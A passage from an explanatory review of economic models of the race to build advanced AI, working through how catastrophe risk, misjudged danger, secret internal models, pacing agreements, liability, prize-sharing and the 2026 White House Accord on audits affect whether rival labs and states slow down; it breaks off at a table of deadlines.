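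In the third row, the actor has to give up safety to overtake, as the follower does in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Currie. Tan's formulas then give a preemption threshold of 4.3 for D = 20 and 7.1 for D = 40, so a larger catastrophe does deter the actor more.

The last row applies if the rival would also hold back. In Tan's example, if AGI is worth 4 and D is 20, deploying alone has a payoff of −1.8, whereas each side gets 0 if neither deploys, so restraint is the best response to restraint. This holds throughout the suicide region, because the leader's payoff is negative there by definition. The suicide region is therefore a coordination game if each side makes a single choice between deploying and waiting. A larger D widens the range of AGI values for which mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

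Greater danger also reduces how much a rival must trust the other to wait before waiting itself. Suppose that if both rivals try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With D = 20, a rival should wait if it thinks there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the other will wait. With D = 40, a 16 per cent chance is enough.

Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes the situation before a race begins. He argues that once the race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. If the rival is certain to deploy whatever happens, no trust is possible and the cancellation holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against such a rival, because they consider this certainty unrealistic. Tan accepts that the danger counts again if reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time.

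Tan's thresholds are also based on payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out what the rivals could gain by waiting together. In his model, doubling the time spent on safety research would raise the chance of alignment from 80 to 96 per cent. With D = 20 and AGI still worth 4, the leader's payoff would rise from −1.8 to 2.0 and the follower's from −4 to −0.8. Both rivals could therefore benefit from mutual restraint that only delays AGI.

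There is some evidence about how company leaders see their position. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Hassabis's answer fits a coordination game better than a prisoner's dilemma, although a leader who would advocate a pause might still not keep to one.

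### More dangerous technology in Currie's race

In Currie's growth model, overtaking always adds danger, so the follower gives up sooner if each unit of AI is more dangerous. The table uses the corrected formula for the lowest equilibrium, with a loser's shortfall of 30 per cent, a lead of 1.8 and Jones's values for growth and the value of life. The last column shows the results with higher risk aversion.

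| Danger per unit (σ) | AI use | Survival | Winner's expected utility | Survival if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,922 | 5% | 16.1 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 239 | 9% | 2.7 | 85% |
| 0.02 | 90 | 17% | 2.5 | 83% |
| 0.04 | 15 | 54% | 4.1 | 89% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 100% | 6.0 | 100% |

With log utility, making each unit four times as dangerous, from 0.01 to 0.04, raises the chance of survival from 9 to 54 per cent and leaves the leader better off. Above a σ of about 0.05, the follower would not overtake even a leader that used no AI. The leader then gets 6, as it would without the technology. The follower gets about 5.6, because the model gives the loser 30 per cent less consumption even when the winner uses no AI. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that a higher hazard lowers both limits on how far their firms advance, even though a disaster would hit both firms.

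Safer technology lowers the chance of survival here because rivals increase their AI use by more than enough to offset the added safety, an extreme form of risk compensation. The follower still gives up when a year of life is worth about g/σ + 0.36/(σΔ) years of consumption, and halving σ doubles this threshold. Since a year of life is already worth 6 years' consumption today, AI use has to more than double to reach the new threshold, so the total danger, σ times AI use, rises. As σ approaches zero, the total danger approaches 1 + 0.36/(gΔ), or 2.98, and the chance of survival falls to about 5 per cent.

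Currie's draft describes a U-shaped relationship, both in the race and for the planner, with survival least likely at intermediate levels of danger. With log utility, only the winner's expected utility in the race has this shape. It is lowest at a σ of about 0.017 and very high when σ is tiny, because the survivors' enormous wealth then makes up for a 95 per cent chance of extinction. The chance of survival in the race rises steadily with σ until neither side uses AI. The planner's chance of survival also rises, from about 37 per cent when σ is close to zero to 100 per cent when σ is above 0.017. The draft's uncorrected formula gives the same pattern.

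Currie's description does hold with higher risk aversion. When γ is 2, survival in the race falls from 96 to 83 per cent and then rises to 100. In this case, rivals soon become rich enough to stop, even if further units would be very safe. Survival under the planner is also U-shaped but never falls below about 94 per cent.

Extra danger never makes a planner better off, because a planner can always decline to use a technology. Rivals can benefit from extra danger because it deters the follower from overtaking. This requires one rival to have a lead, since a level rival could overtake with almost no extra risk. The danger must also grow with AI use. If any AGI carried an additional 20 per cent risk, however little AI the winner had used, the follower's payoffs from overtaking and from accepting defeat would both be multiplied by 0.8. The extra risk would then cancel, as Tan argues, and the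 follower's choice would not change.

### When an actor underestimates the danger

Rivals respond to the danger they perceive, so a more dangerous technology slows the race only if they recognise the danger. Suppose the true σ in Currie's model is 0.04 but one or both rivals believe it is 0.01. The leader moves first, and each side knows what the other believes.

| Who underestimates the danger | AI use | True chance of survival |
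|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 54% |
| The follower | 40 | 20% |
| The leader | 40 | 20% |
| Both | 239 | 0.007% |

A mistaken follower will give up only if the leader uses 239 units. The leader knows that this would almost certainly kill everyone, so it lets the follower win. The follower then uses 40 units, the level that would be best if σ really were 0.01. If the leader is the mistaken one, it also uses 40 units, although 15 would deter the follower.

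One mistaken actor can therefore reverse the effect of greater danger. If the true σ is 0.06, rivals who know this use no AI and survive. If either believes σ is 0.01, that side uses 40 units as before, and the chance of survival is 9 per cent.

Mistakes can also draw a better-informed rival into the race. In the example for Abraham and colleagues' model, suppose one country believes c is 1 and the other believes it is 2. The first country accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it gets 2.4 by holding back alone and 4 by accelerating, so it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues leave such differences in perception to future work.

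A serious mistake becomes more likely as the number of competitors grows. If each actor has an independent 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger, the chance that at least one of five does so is 41 per cent. In a related problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member's judgement may decide for everyone. Currie expects that when risks are very high, some team is more likely to radically underestimate them, and sees this as a further reason to raise public awareness.

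*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states increasingly recognise the harm that losing control of AI would do. It cites a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is evidence of concern, but not of whether governments think a catastrophe would be much worse than defeat, which is what matters in the model. Company leaders have described the risk differently. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have put the risk of doom at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero".

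A limited disaster might therefore slow the race more than Tan expects, if it corrects a mistaken belief. In the example with a true σ of 0.04, persuading a single mistaken rival would raise the chance of survival from 20 to 54 per cent. But the rivals would have to conclude that their own systems are dangerous. If each decided that only the other's systems were dangerous, the saviour premium would give both a stronger reason to hurry.

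## Racing and pacing when rivals can respond over time

Whether danger slows a race depends largely on how each side expects its rival to respond to restraint. An actor that chooses its AI use only once has to guess, but one that can watch its rival and change speed can hold back for as long as the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, finished in September 2026, the same month Amodei called for pacing, models two profit-seeking firms that can adjust to each other in this way. Tan assumes that a rival accelerates by default, whereas in their model that is only one possible equilibrium.

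### A moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. One unit of time at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1. This g is unrelated to the g in Jones's model, which is growth per unit. A firm races when it develops at speed 1 and paces when it moves along the threshold at speed g.

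Danger arises only when the leader's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard depends on how far above it is. If the leader pauses, the danger continues until safety research catches up with the existing system. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit.

In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β = 1 when both race and half as fast when both pace. With a discount rate r of 3, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times current profit. If the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, racing forever from the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) times current profit, because the hazard works like extra discounting.

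### Three ranges of danger

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold. They find two cutoffs:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; no lasting pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

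If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth, here 0.5, and avoids the hazard. When the hazard is below 0.5, both prefer joint racing to joint pacing. Pacing cannot last in that case. Its rival can go no faster than racing, so a firm that starts racing is sure of at least its payoff from joint racing.

A leader that slows down alone gives up more, because its own progress adds (1 − g)α, or 1, less to its profit while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If the hazard is below 1, a leader whose rival will race regardless should therefore race too. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in a coordination game. Both would be better off if they both paced, but each prefers to race if the other will.

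Above 1, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. Some dangerous outcomes remain possible, because if the firms are exactly level and one keeps racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

The next table shows these incentives for a leader that is on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead. If the leader paces until the follower catches up, its payoff depends on what the two do next. Fudenberg and Koh compare the first two payoffs in the middle row, and the other payoffs come from the same formulas.

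| Hazard | Both race throughout | Leader paces, then both race | Leader paces, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.394 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is ten years, a firm that races while its rival stands still raises its profit by about 22 per cent a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year. The cutoffs are much higher if profits grow quickly. They would be about 17 and 35 per cent a year for a firm that could double its profit every year but whose rival's progress would halve that growth rate. The researchers in the survey that Jones cites put the total risk at only 5 or 10 per cent, so firms that shared those beliefs and had that much to gain would probably race.

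### What the leader does

In the pacing equilibrium, only the leader has to hold back. The follower races until it catches up, and this adds no danger. A leader on the threshold moves along it at speed g. A leader above the threshold pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety research catches up and then pace together.

If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the leader may race a little further before it pauses, because the first steps carry little danger. With a constant hazard, the leader never gains from delaying its pause, so it either pauses at once or races forever.

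A firm races forever if safety research is too far behind. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold. Beyond that, they would lose too much growth while waiting and be exposed to the danger for too long. Slowing down early is therefore better in this model, since firms well past the threshold have no reason to stop.

A long lead can also prevent restraint. With a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold paces if it is less than about 0.29 units ahead and races forever otherwise. When the lead is long, joint pacing is a long way off, and while the leader waits for the follower to draw level, its profit grows more slowly and is reduced by the follower's progress. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Currie, a longer lead usually makes the leader more careful, because the leader only has to stay in front. Above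 the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however long its lead is.

The payoffs in the middle row also show how much a leader must trust the follower before pacing. Pacing lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 per cent if the follower keeps racing after drawing level, and raises it by 7 per cent if the follower then paces too. The leader should pace if it thinks the chance that the follower will pace is at least 17 per cent. With a lead of 0.2, that threshold is 48 per cent.

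Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind unilaterally. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In the model, too, such a short wait would do little by itself. It would matter mainly if it led rivals to expect more restraint from each other.

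### Faster safety progress and greater patience

When safety research is faster, firms give up less by pacing, because they go almost as fast as firms that race. With a hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, firms cannot sustain pacing if g is below 0.1. From 0.1 to 0.55, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 0.55, racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much:

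effective hazard = 1/(value of racing) − (r − α + β)

The effective hazard is an average of the hazards the firms would face during a race, weighted toward the moments that contribute most to their payoff. In one example, the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by about 6.4 for each unit above it. The hazard keeps growing as the firms race, but they discount the later part of the race heavily, so the effective hazard is only 0.9.

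Patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part. If the discount rate falls from 3 to 2, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to 1.12, above the upper cutoff. If the discount rate rises to 4, the effective hazard falls to 0.74. Patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant.

Even very fast safety research does not always end the racing equilibrium. If g is close to 1, racing firms move away from the threshold slowly, and if the hazard starts from zero, the danger they face also grows slowly. With the values used here and g almost 1, racing from every position remains an equilibrium unless the hazard rises by more than 4 per unit of distance.

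### The threat of renewed racing

Suppose two level firms are pacing and the hazard is 0.9. A firm that raced while its rival kept pacing would get 0.417 instead of 0.4, but if the rival responded at once by racing too, the firm would get only 0.345. A firm can therefore sustain pacing by promising to follow a grim trigger strategy, which means pacing as long as its rival does and racing forever if the rival ever departs from the agreed path.

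Below the upper cutoff, a firm's threat to race if its rival races is credible, because racing is then its best response. Above the cutoff, the firms do not need the threat, because a firm does worse by racing alone than by pacing, even if its rival never reacts.

No threat can sustain pacing below the lower cutoff. A firm that races always gets at least the value of joint racing, so its rival cannot threaten it with anything worse. Fudenberg and Koh extend this result to other profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Permanent pacing is then possible only if it is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the firms will reach, so it is impossible if racing becomes more attractive later, perhaps close to a very large prize.

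Firms can also cooperate in a way that is more dangerous than pacing. When r + λ is below α and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, they can get a higher average payoff than pacing would give them by taking turns to race while the other waits. Each accepts its turn as follower because it will later have a long lead and because both would race forever if either broke the pattern. In the example with a discount rate of 3, the firms are too impatient for this arrangement.

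### Hidden models

Companies can develop a model long before anyone outside sees it. In November 2026, Mills reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about their companies' unreleased models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Fudenberg and Koh account for this delay by assuming that a new model becomes public, earns profits and creates danger only after a lag L. A firm that stops pacing can then race unnoticed for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

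Let B(L) be the value of breaking away when the rival paces until it finds out and then races forever. Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which

B(L*) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

The right-hand side is the value of pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of breaking away is

B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

It rises from 0.345 with no lag towards 0.417 with a very long one, and reaches 0.4 when L is 0.61. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

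| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag (L*) | Hidden lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing fails if the lag is long enough for a lone racer to raise its profit by about 19 per cent. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at any lag because breaking away is unprofitable even if the rival never finds out. But once there is a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, since neither of two evenly matched firms can reduce the danger alone.

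Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to wait longer before releasing their best models, because safeguards, user interfaces and legal work take effort away from research, and because reaching superintelligence first would earn far more than selling today's models. As progress accelerates, a delay of the same length also means a larger capability gap between internal and public models.

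Patel also believes that the most dangerous place to use an untrustworthy model is the data centre where it helps to build its successor. In the lag model, hidden models are harmless until release. If they were dangerous at once, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned anything, which would make secret racing less tempting. But if a hidden model also speeds up research, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes secret racing more tempting.

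Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, as banks sometimes give their supervisors, and he has committed Anthropic to this. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from such a commitment because it leaves each with less to gain from breaking away. This works only if the rival also learns what the evaluators find, because the rival's response is what deters a firm from breaking away.

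Patel would prohibit a company from using a model to build its successor until the model has been publicly available for 90 days. Public access would give rivals information about the model directly. A waiting period without public release, such as Anthropic's 14 days, slows research but gives rivals no information about the hidden model.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cannot restart once it stops, and that the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the technology advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. In one example, these limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 units. A firm can safely stop at the upper limit because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

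A delay in detection causes a different problem here. It hides the fact that a firm has stopped, so the rival keeps advancing, takes profit from the firm and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. With exponential profits and a constant hazard of at least α, this happens when the average delay exceeds

(λ + β − α)/(αr)

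For α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a hazard of 3, the limit is a third of a unit of time. In the model with reversible speeds, firms facing this much danger could pace however long the lag, because a firm would not gain by racing alone even if its rival never noticed. When detection is fast, both firms eventually stop, but each would like proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. On average, they go past the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

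The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. If each thinks its rival will probably never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because firms lose less by waiting for proof and stopping simultaneously is no longer an equilibrium. Once detection is fast enough, one firm can stop first and let the other follow.

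### Two firms, outside research and a known threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has only two firms. A third firm that never slowed down would eventually overtake them and create the danger itself. If g is 0.5, a third firm that is one year of full-speed work behind would catch up with the pacing firms in two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The limits in *Racing to Ruin* extend to more firms, but only if all of them can see one another stop.

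The model also assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, regardless of what the companies in the race do. But the companies do much of the safety research themselves, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) stresses that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI. Amodei's first essay argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks of later models from the weak models of that time. If g depends on capability in this way, pausing too early would also slow the safety research that the firms are waiting for.

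AI may soon do most of this research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even automated safety research needs time. Suppose AI doubled the speed of both safety research and racing. Profits would then respond twice as quickly to racing, and the cutoffs in the example would double from 0.5 and 1 to 1 and 2. A hazard of 0.9 would no longer be enough to sustain pacing, even though safety research would be keeping up with racing as well as before.

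The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows where the threshold is. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not remove the danger. The example supports his concern, because if the firms misjudge the threshold and pace just above it, they face the full hazard of 0.9 indefinitely. Pacing is then worth 0.29, less than the 0.345 from racing.

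The firms could leave a safety margin by pacing below the threshold. But a larger margin would give a firm that broke away more time to race without danger, which makes breaking away more tempting. With a hazard of 0.9 and no lag, the threat of renewed racing can sustain a margin of only about 0.11 units. If the firms' estimates of the threshold could be wrong by more than that, voluntary pacing could not fully protect them.

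Uncertainty can also encourage restraint if firms learn from each other's experience. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may delay deployment so that its rivals experiment first. When the advantage of moving first is large, firms instead deploy too early, and this is more likely if their technologies are similar.

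## Sharing the gains, liability and common limits on speed

Voluntary pacing breaks down if the danger looks too small, if rivals can hide their models for too long, or if a newcomer refuses to slow down. Governments, or the rivals themselves, could instead change the game. The main proposals act on different parts of it:

| Intervention | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Sharing the prize | The loser's shortfall (b), and the part of enmity (e) that comes from it |
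| Liability | The risk externality, by adding to the deployer's own loss |
| Trading technology for restraint | The loser's shortfall, while keeping the lead (Δ) from growing |
| Publishing all discoveries | The contest and the risk externality |
| A common limit on speed | AI use (a) itself |
| Safety audits | Danger per unit (σ) |

### Pledging part of the prize

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away a large share of any extremely large profits it later makes from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that it could also make the race safer. They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety is Δ/e.

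Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Let d measure how little the companies value the donations, from 0 if a donated dollar is as good as a dollar of their own profit to 1 if it is as bad as disaster. After a safe race, the payoffs are

winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d)

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

The donations do the same good whoever wins, so the last term is the same in both lines. Only the part that the winner keeps separates winning from losing. Dividing the difference by the winner's payoff gives the new enmity:

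new enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to two companies that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 and d = 0.2.

| Share pledged (τ) | New enmity | Disaster risk | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 45% | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 27% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

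Each company does best if both join a clause that promises the whole prize to good causes. A safe world with that outcome is worth 0.8 to each company, while the race without a clause is worth 0.25. Joining is most attractive when the race is most dangerous, because the companies then have the most to gain from safety.

The choice of causes matters a great deal, because a clause lowers the risk only if the companies value what the money is spent on, even when a rival has earned it. If d is 1, the clause shrinks the winner's and the loser's payoffs in the same proportion, so enmity and the risk don't change.

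The effect of a pledge also depends on what the companies know. If neither knows its own or its rival's capability, pledging 56 per cent of the prize is enough for total safety in this example. If each knows only its own, pledging half the prize lowers the risk only from 78 to 74 per cent, and any pledge short of the whole prize leaves it above 67 per cent, because, as before, the weakest companies have almost nothing to lose by cutting safety.

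A company that joined alone would bind itself but not its rivals, so Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. They also ask whether a company would back out once it learned it was ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and half the prize pledged, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72 and both companies gain. Only a leader with a lead above 0.45 would prefer no clause, and the chance of such a lead is about 1 per cent here.

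Making the winner pay is harder, because a company that controls transformative AI might be able to disrupt the courts that should enforce its promise. Bova and colleagues answer that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but that does not mean they can find one. States would face the same problem, and much of what they compete for, such as military security, is hard to give away.

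### How equal the split must be

In Tan's model, prize-sharing has to go much further before it stops the race. The follower receives a share S of an aligned system's value V, and both rivals lose D if the system is misaligned. A rival deploys too early if leading beats following while the two together expect to lose. To remove that temptation, the point at which leading becomes as good as following has to coincide with the planner's threshold, where the two payoffs add up to zero. Both payoffs must then be zero. Solving for the share gives

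S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where π is the chance of alignment and I is the cost of deployment. With the earlier values of π = 0.8 and I = 1, the follower needs 40 per cent of the value when D is 10, 44 per cent when D is 20 and 47 per cent when D is 40. The share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse.

Giving the follower a small share of the gains does little to make leading less attractive. When the follower gets nothing, leading becomes attractive once AGI is worth 1.25. A 20 per cent share raises that threshold only to about 2.1, while a 44 per cent share raises it to 11.25. The catastrophe cancels in Tan's comparison, so only the deployment cost deters a rival from leading. The threshold is that cost divided by (1 − 2S)π, where S is the follower's share, so it rises steeply only as S approaches one half.

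Tan would set the share above S* as a margin for error, reasoning that the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. Bostrom would object that some of those losses are permanent, because people die while waiting.

### Making the deployer pay

Liability works on the other side of the comparison. Suppose a regulator charges the deployer a penalty P if its system turns out to be misaligned, and the winner takes the whole prize. The payoffs become

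leader: πV − (1 − π)(D + P) − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

D still cancels, but P does not, because only the leader pays it. Leading is better than following once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

The planner counts the losses of both rivals and would deploy only if V exceeded

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

The two thresholds are equal when P = 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule. With D = 20, a penalty of 40 raises the deployment threshold from 1.25 to 11.25. A smaller penalty can also help. If AGI is worth 4, any penalty above 11 makes following better than leading.

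Tan concludes that a penalty of 2D eliminates the suicide region, but it does so only from the planner's point of view. At the new threshold, the leader and the follower each expect to lose 4, so a rival may still deploy at an expected loss because waiting would be just as bad. The money they lose goes to whoever collects the penalty. If the follower received the penalty as compensation, a penalty of D would be enough. The threshold would again be 11.25, and both rivals would expect to break even there. Ordinary liability for harm works this way, since the party at fault pays the victim.

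Nobody would be left to collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so Tan wants developers to put up the money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond held by a legally separate entity. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not a disaster followed.

With this design, the deposit in the example could be 8 instead of 40, because a developer that deploys without a certificate would always pay, not only in the 20 per cent of cases in which the system is misaligned. But a developer with a certificate would pay nothing and have as much reason to hurry as before. Safety would therefore depend mostly on the certificate, which would prevent a catastrophe only if the tests behind it could detect misalignment.

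Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends liability mainly for severe disasters that people survive. A leader that expected total dominance might also accept losing its deposit. When the rivals are states, it is unclear who could hold the deposit. Tan would combine liability, which makes deploying early more expensive, with prize-sharing, which reduces the loss from coming second.

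### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might also offer a follower benefits in exchange for giving up the race. Under a bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear powers shared civilian technology with states that gave up pursuing nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022 by Stafford and Trager, applies the same bargain to the race for transformative AI.

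Payments alone would often fail. If the leader paid a lump sum, the laggard could take the money and resume racing. If the leader paid a little each year, its lead would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to compete, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the bargain.

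The conditions depend on two rewards: the benefit of ordinary AI advances along the way and the advantage of reaching transformative AI first. If ordinary advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race when the laggard is far enough behind. If both rewards are high, the laggard also has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain.

In extensions of the model, a bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Sharing may also reduce accidents directly, because a laggard that receives technology the leader has already tested does not have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

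The nuclear record gives the idea some support. About 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, and Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them. They also acknowledge that some countries relied on an ally's nuclear protection, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology. The risk of spreading dangerous technology is probably greater for AI. A country with a civilian reactor still needs to take further steps to build a bomb, whereas a model that speeds up ordinary programming may also speed up research on the forbidden system.

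### One company's restraint and a rule for all

The remedies discussed so far leave each competitor free to choose its speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan compares what happens when one company limits its own research with what happens when a rule applies the same limit to all three companies. In the baseline race, each company puts 50 per cent of its computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

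| Limit on research | Rivals' research if one company adopts it | Risk if one company adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it | Share of the full reduction from acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the company adopts the level that would be best for the three together. Its own slower research accounts for most of the fall in risk. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent, so their response lowers it by only another 4 percentage points.

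Restraining one company mostly benefits its rivals. By Gan's formulas, the restrained company arrives about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 per cent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, because the world is safer and a competitor has effectively left the contest.

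A promise by all three would not last without enforcement either. If two companies kept their research share to 0.06 per cent, the third could choose 5 per cent and raise its expected payoff by about 70 per cent, because it would take most of the prize while adding only moderately to the danger. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can deter such a breach by threatening to resume racing, but companies in Gan's model cannot react because they choose one research share for the whole period.

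### Publishing every discovery

Gan also finds a way to slow the companies to the pace of the common rule without imposing a speed limit. If every company published its capability findings immediately, an ideal form of open source, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Chance would then decide who wins the prize, so the companies would no longer compete for it.

Publication also removes the risk externality. When a company works on its own frontier, extra research brings its own arrival forward by the full amount, but it counts only a third of the harm. On a shared frontier, a company that adds research moves everyone forward, and its contribution is only a third of the total. It gains a third as much from earlier arrival as it would if all three had sped up, and it adds a third as much danger. With V as the value of a month and r as the discount rate, the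 company compares

V/3 with r/3

This is the same as comparing V with r, as the common rule requires. Average research falls to 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.33 per cent if only the contest ended.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short:

- A company that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. In the baseline, each month of lead improves its odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and six months improve them by 57 per cent.
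- Companies can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read published findings too. In Gan's simulations of two countries, slowing the spread of the leader's ideas reduced the danger, and publication would do the opposite.

The hazard in the model is loss of control, so it also leaves out what criminals might do with published systems. The result doesn't explain why a company would start publishing while its rivals kept their findings secret. Ideal open source would need enforcement as much as a speed limit would, and hidden research may be harder to find than a large data centre.

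### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen audits over limits on speed. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. According to Gan, the text asks each company for four layers of control:

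1. internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they are aligned, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies wrote that they are "committed to doing this" and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, as calling the accord "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies decide the scope of their own oversight.

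The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
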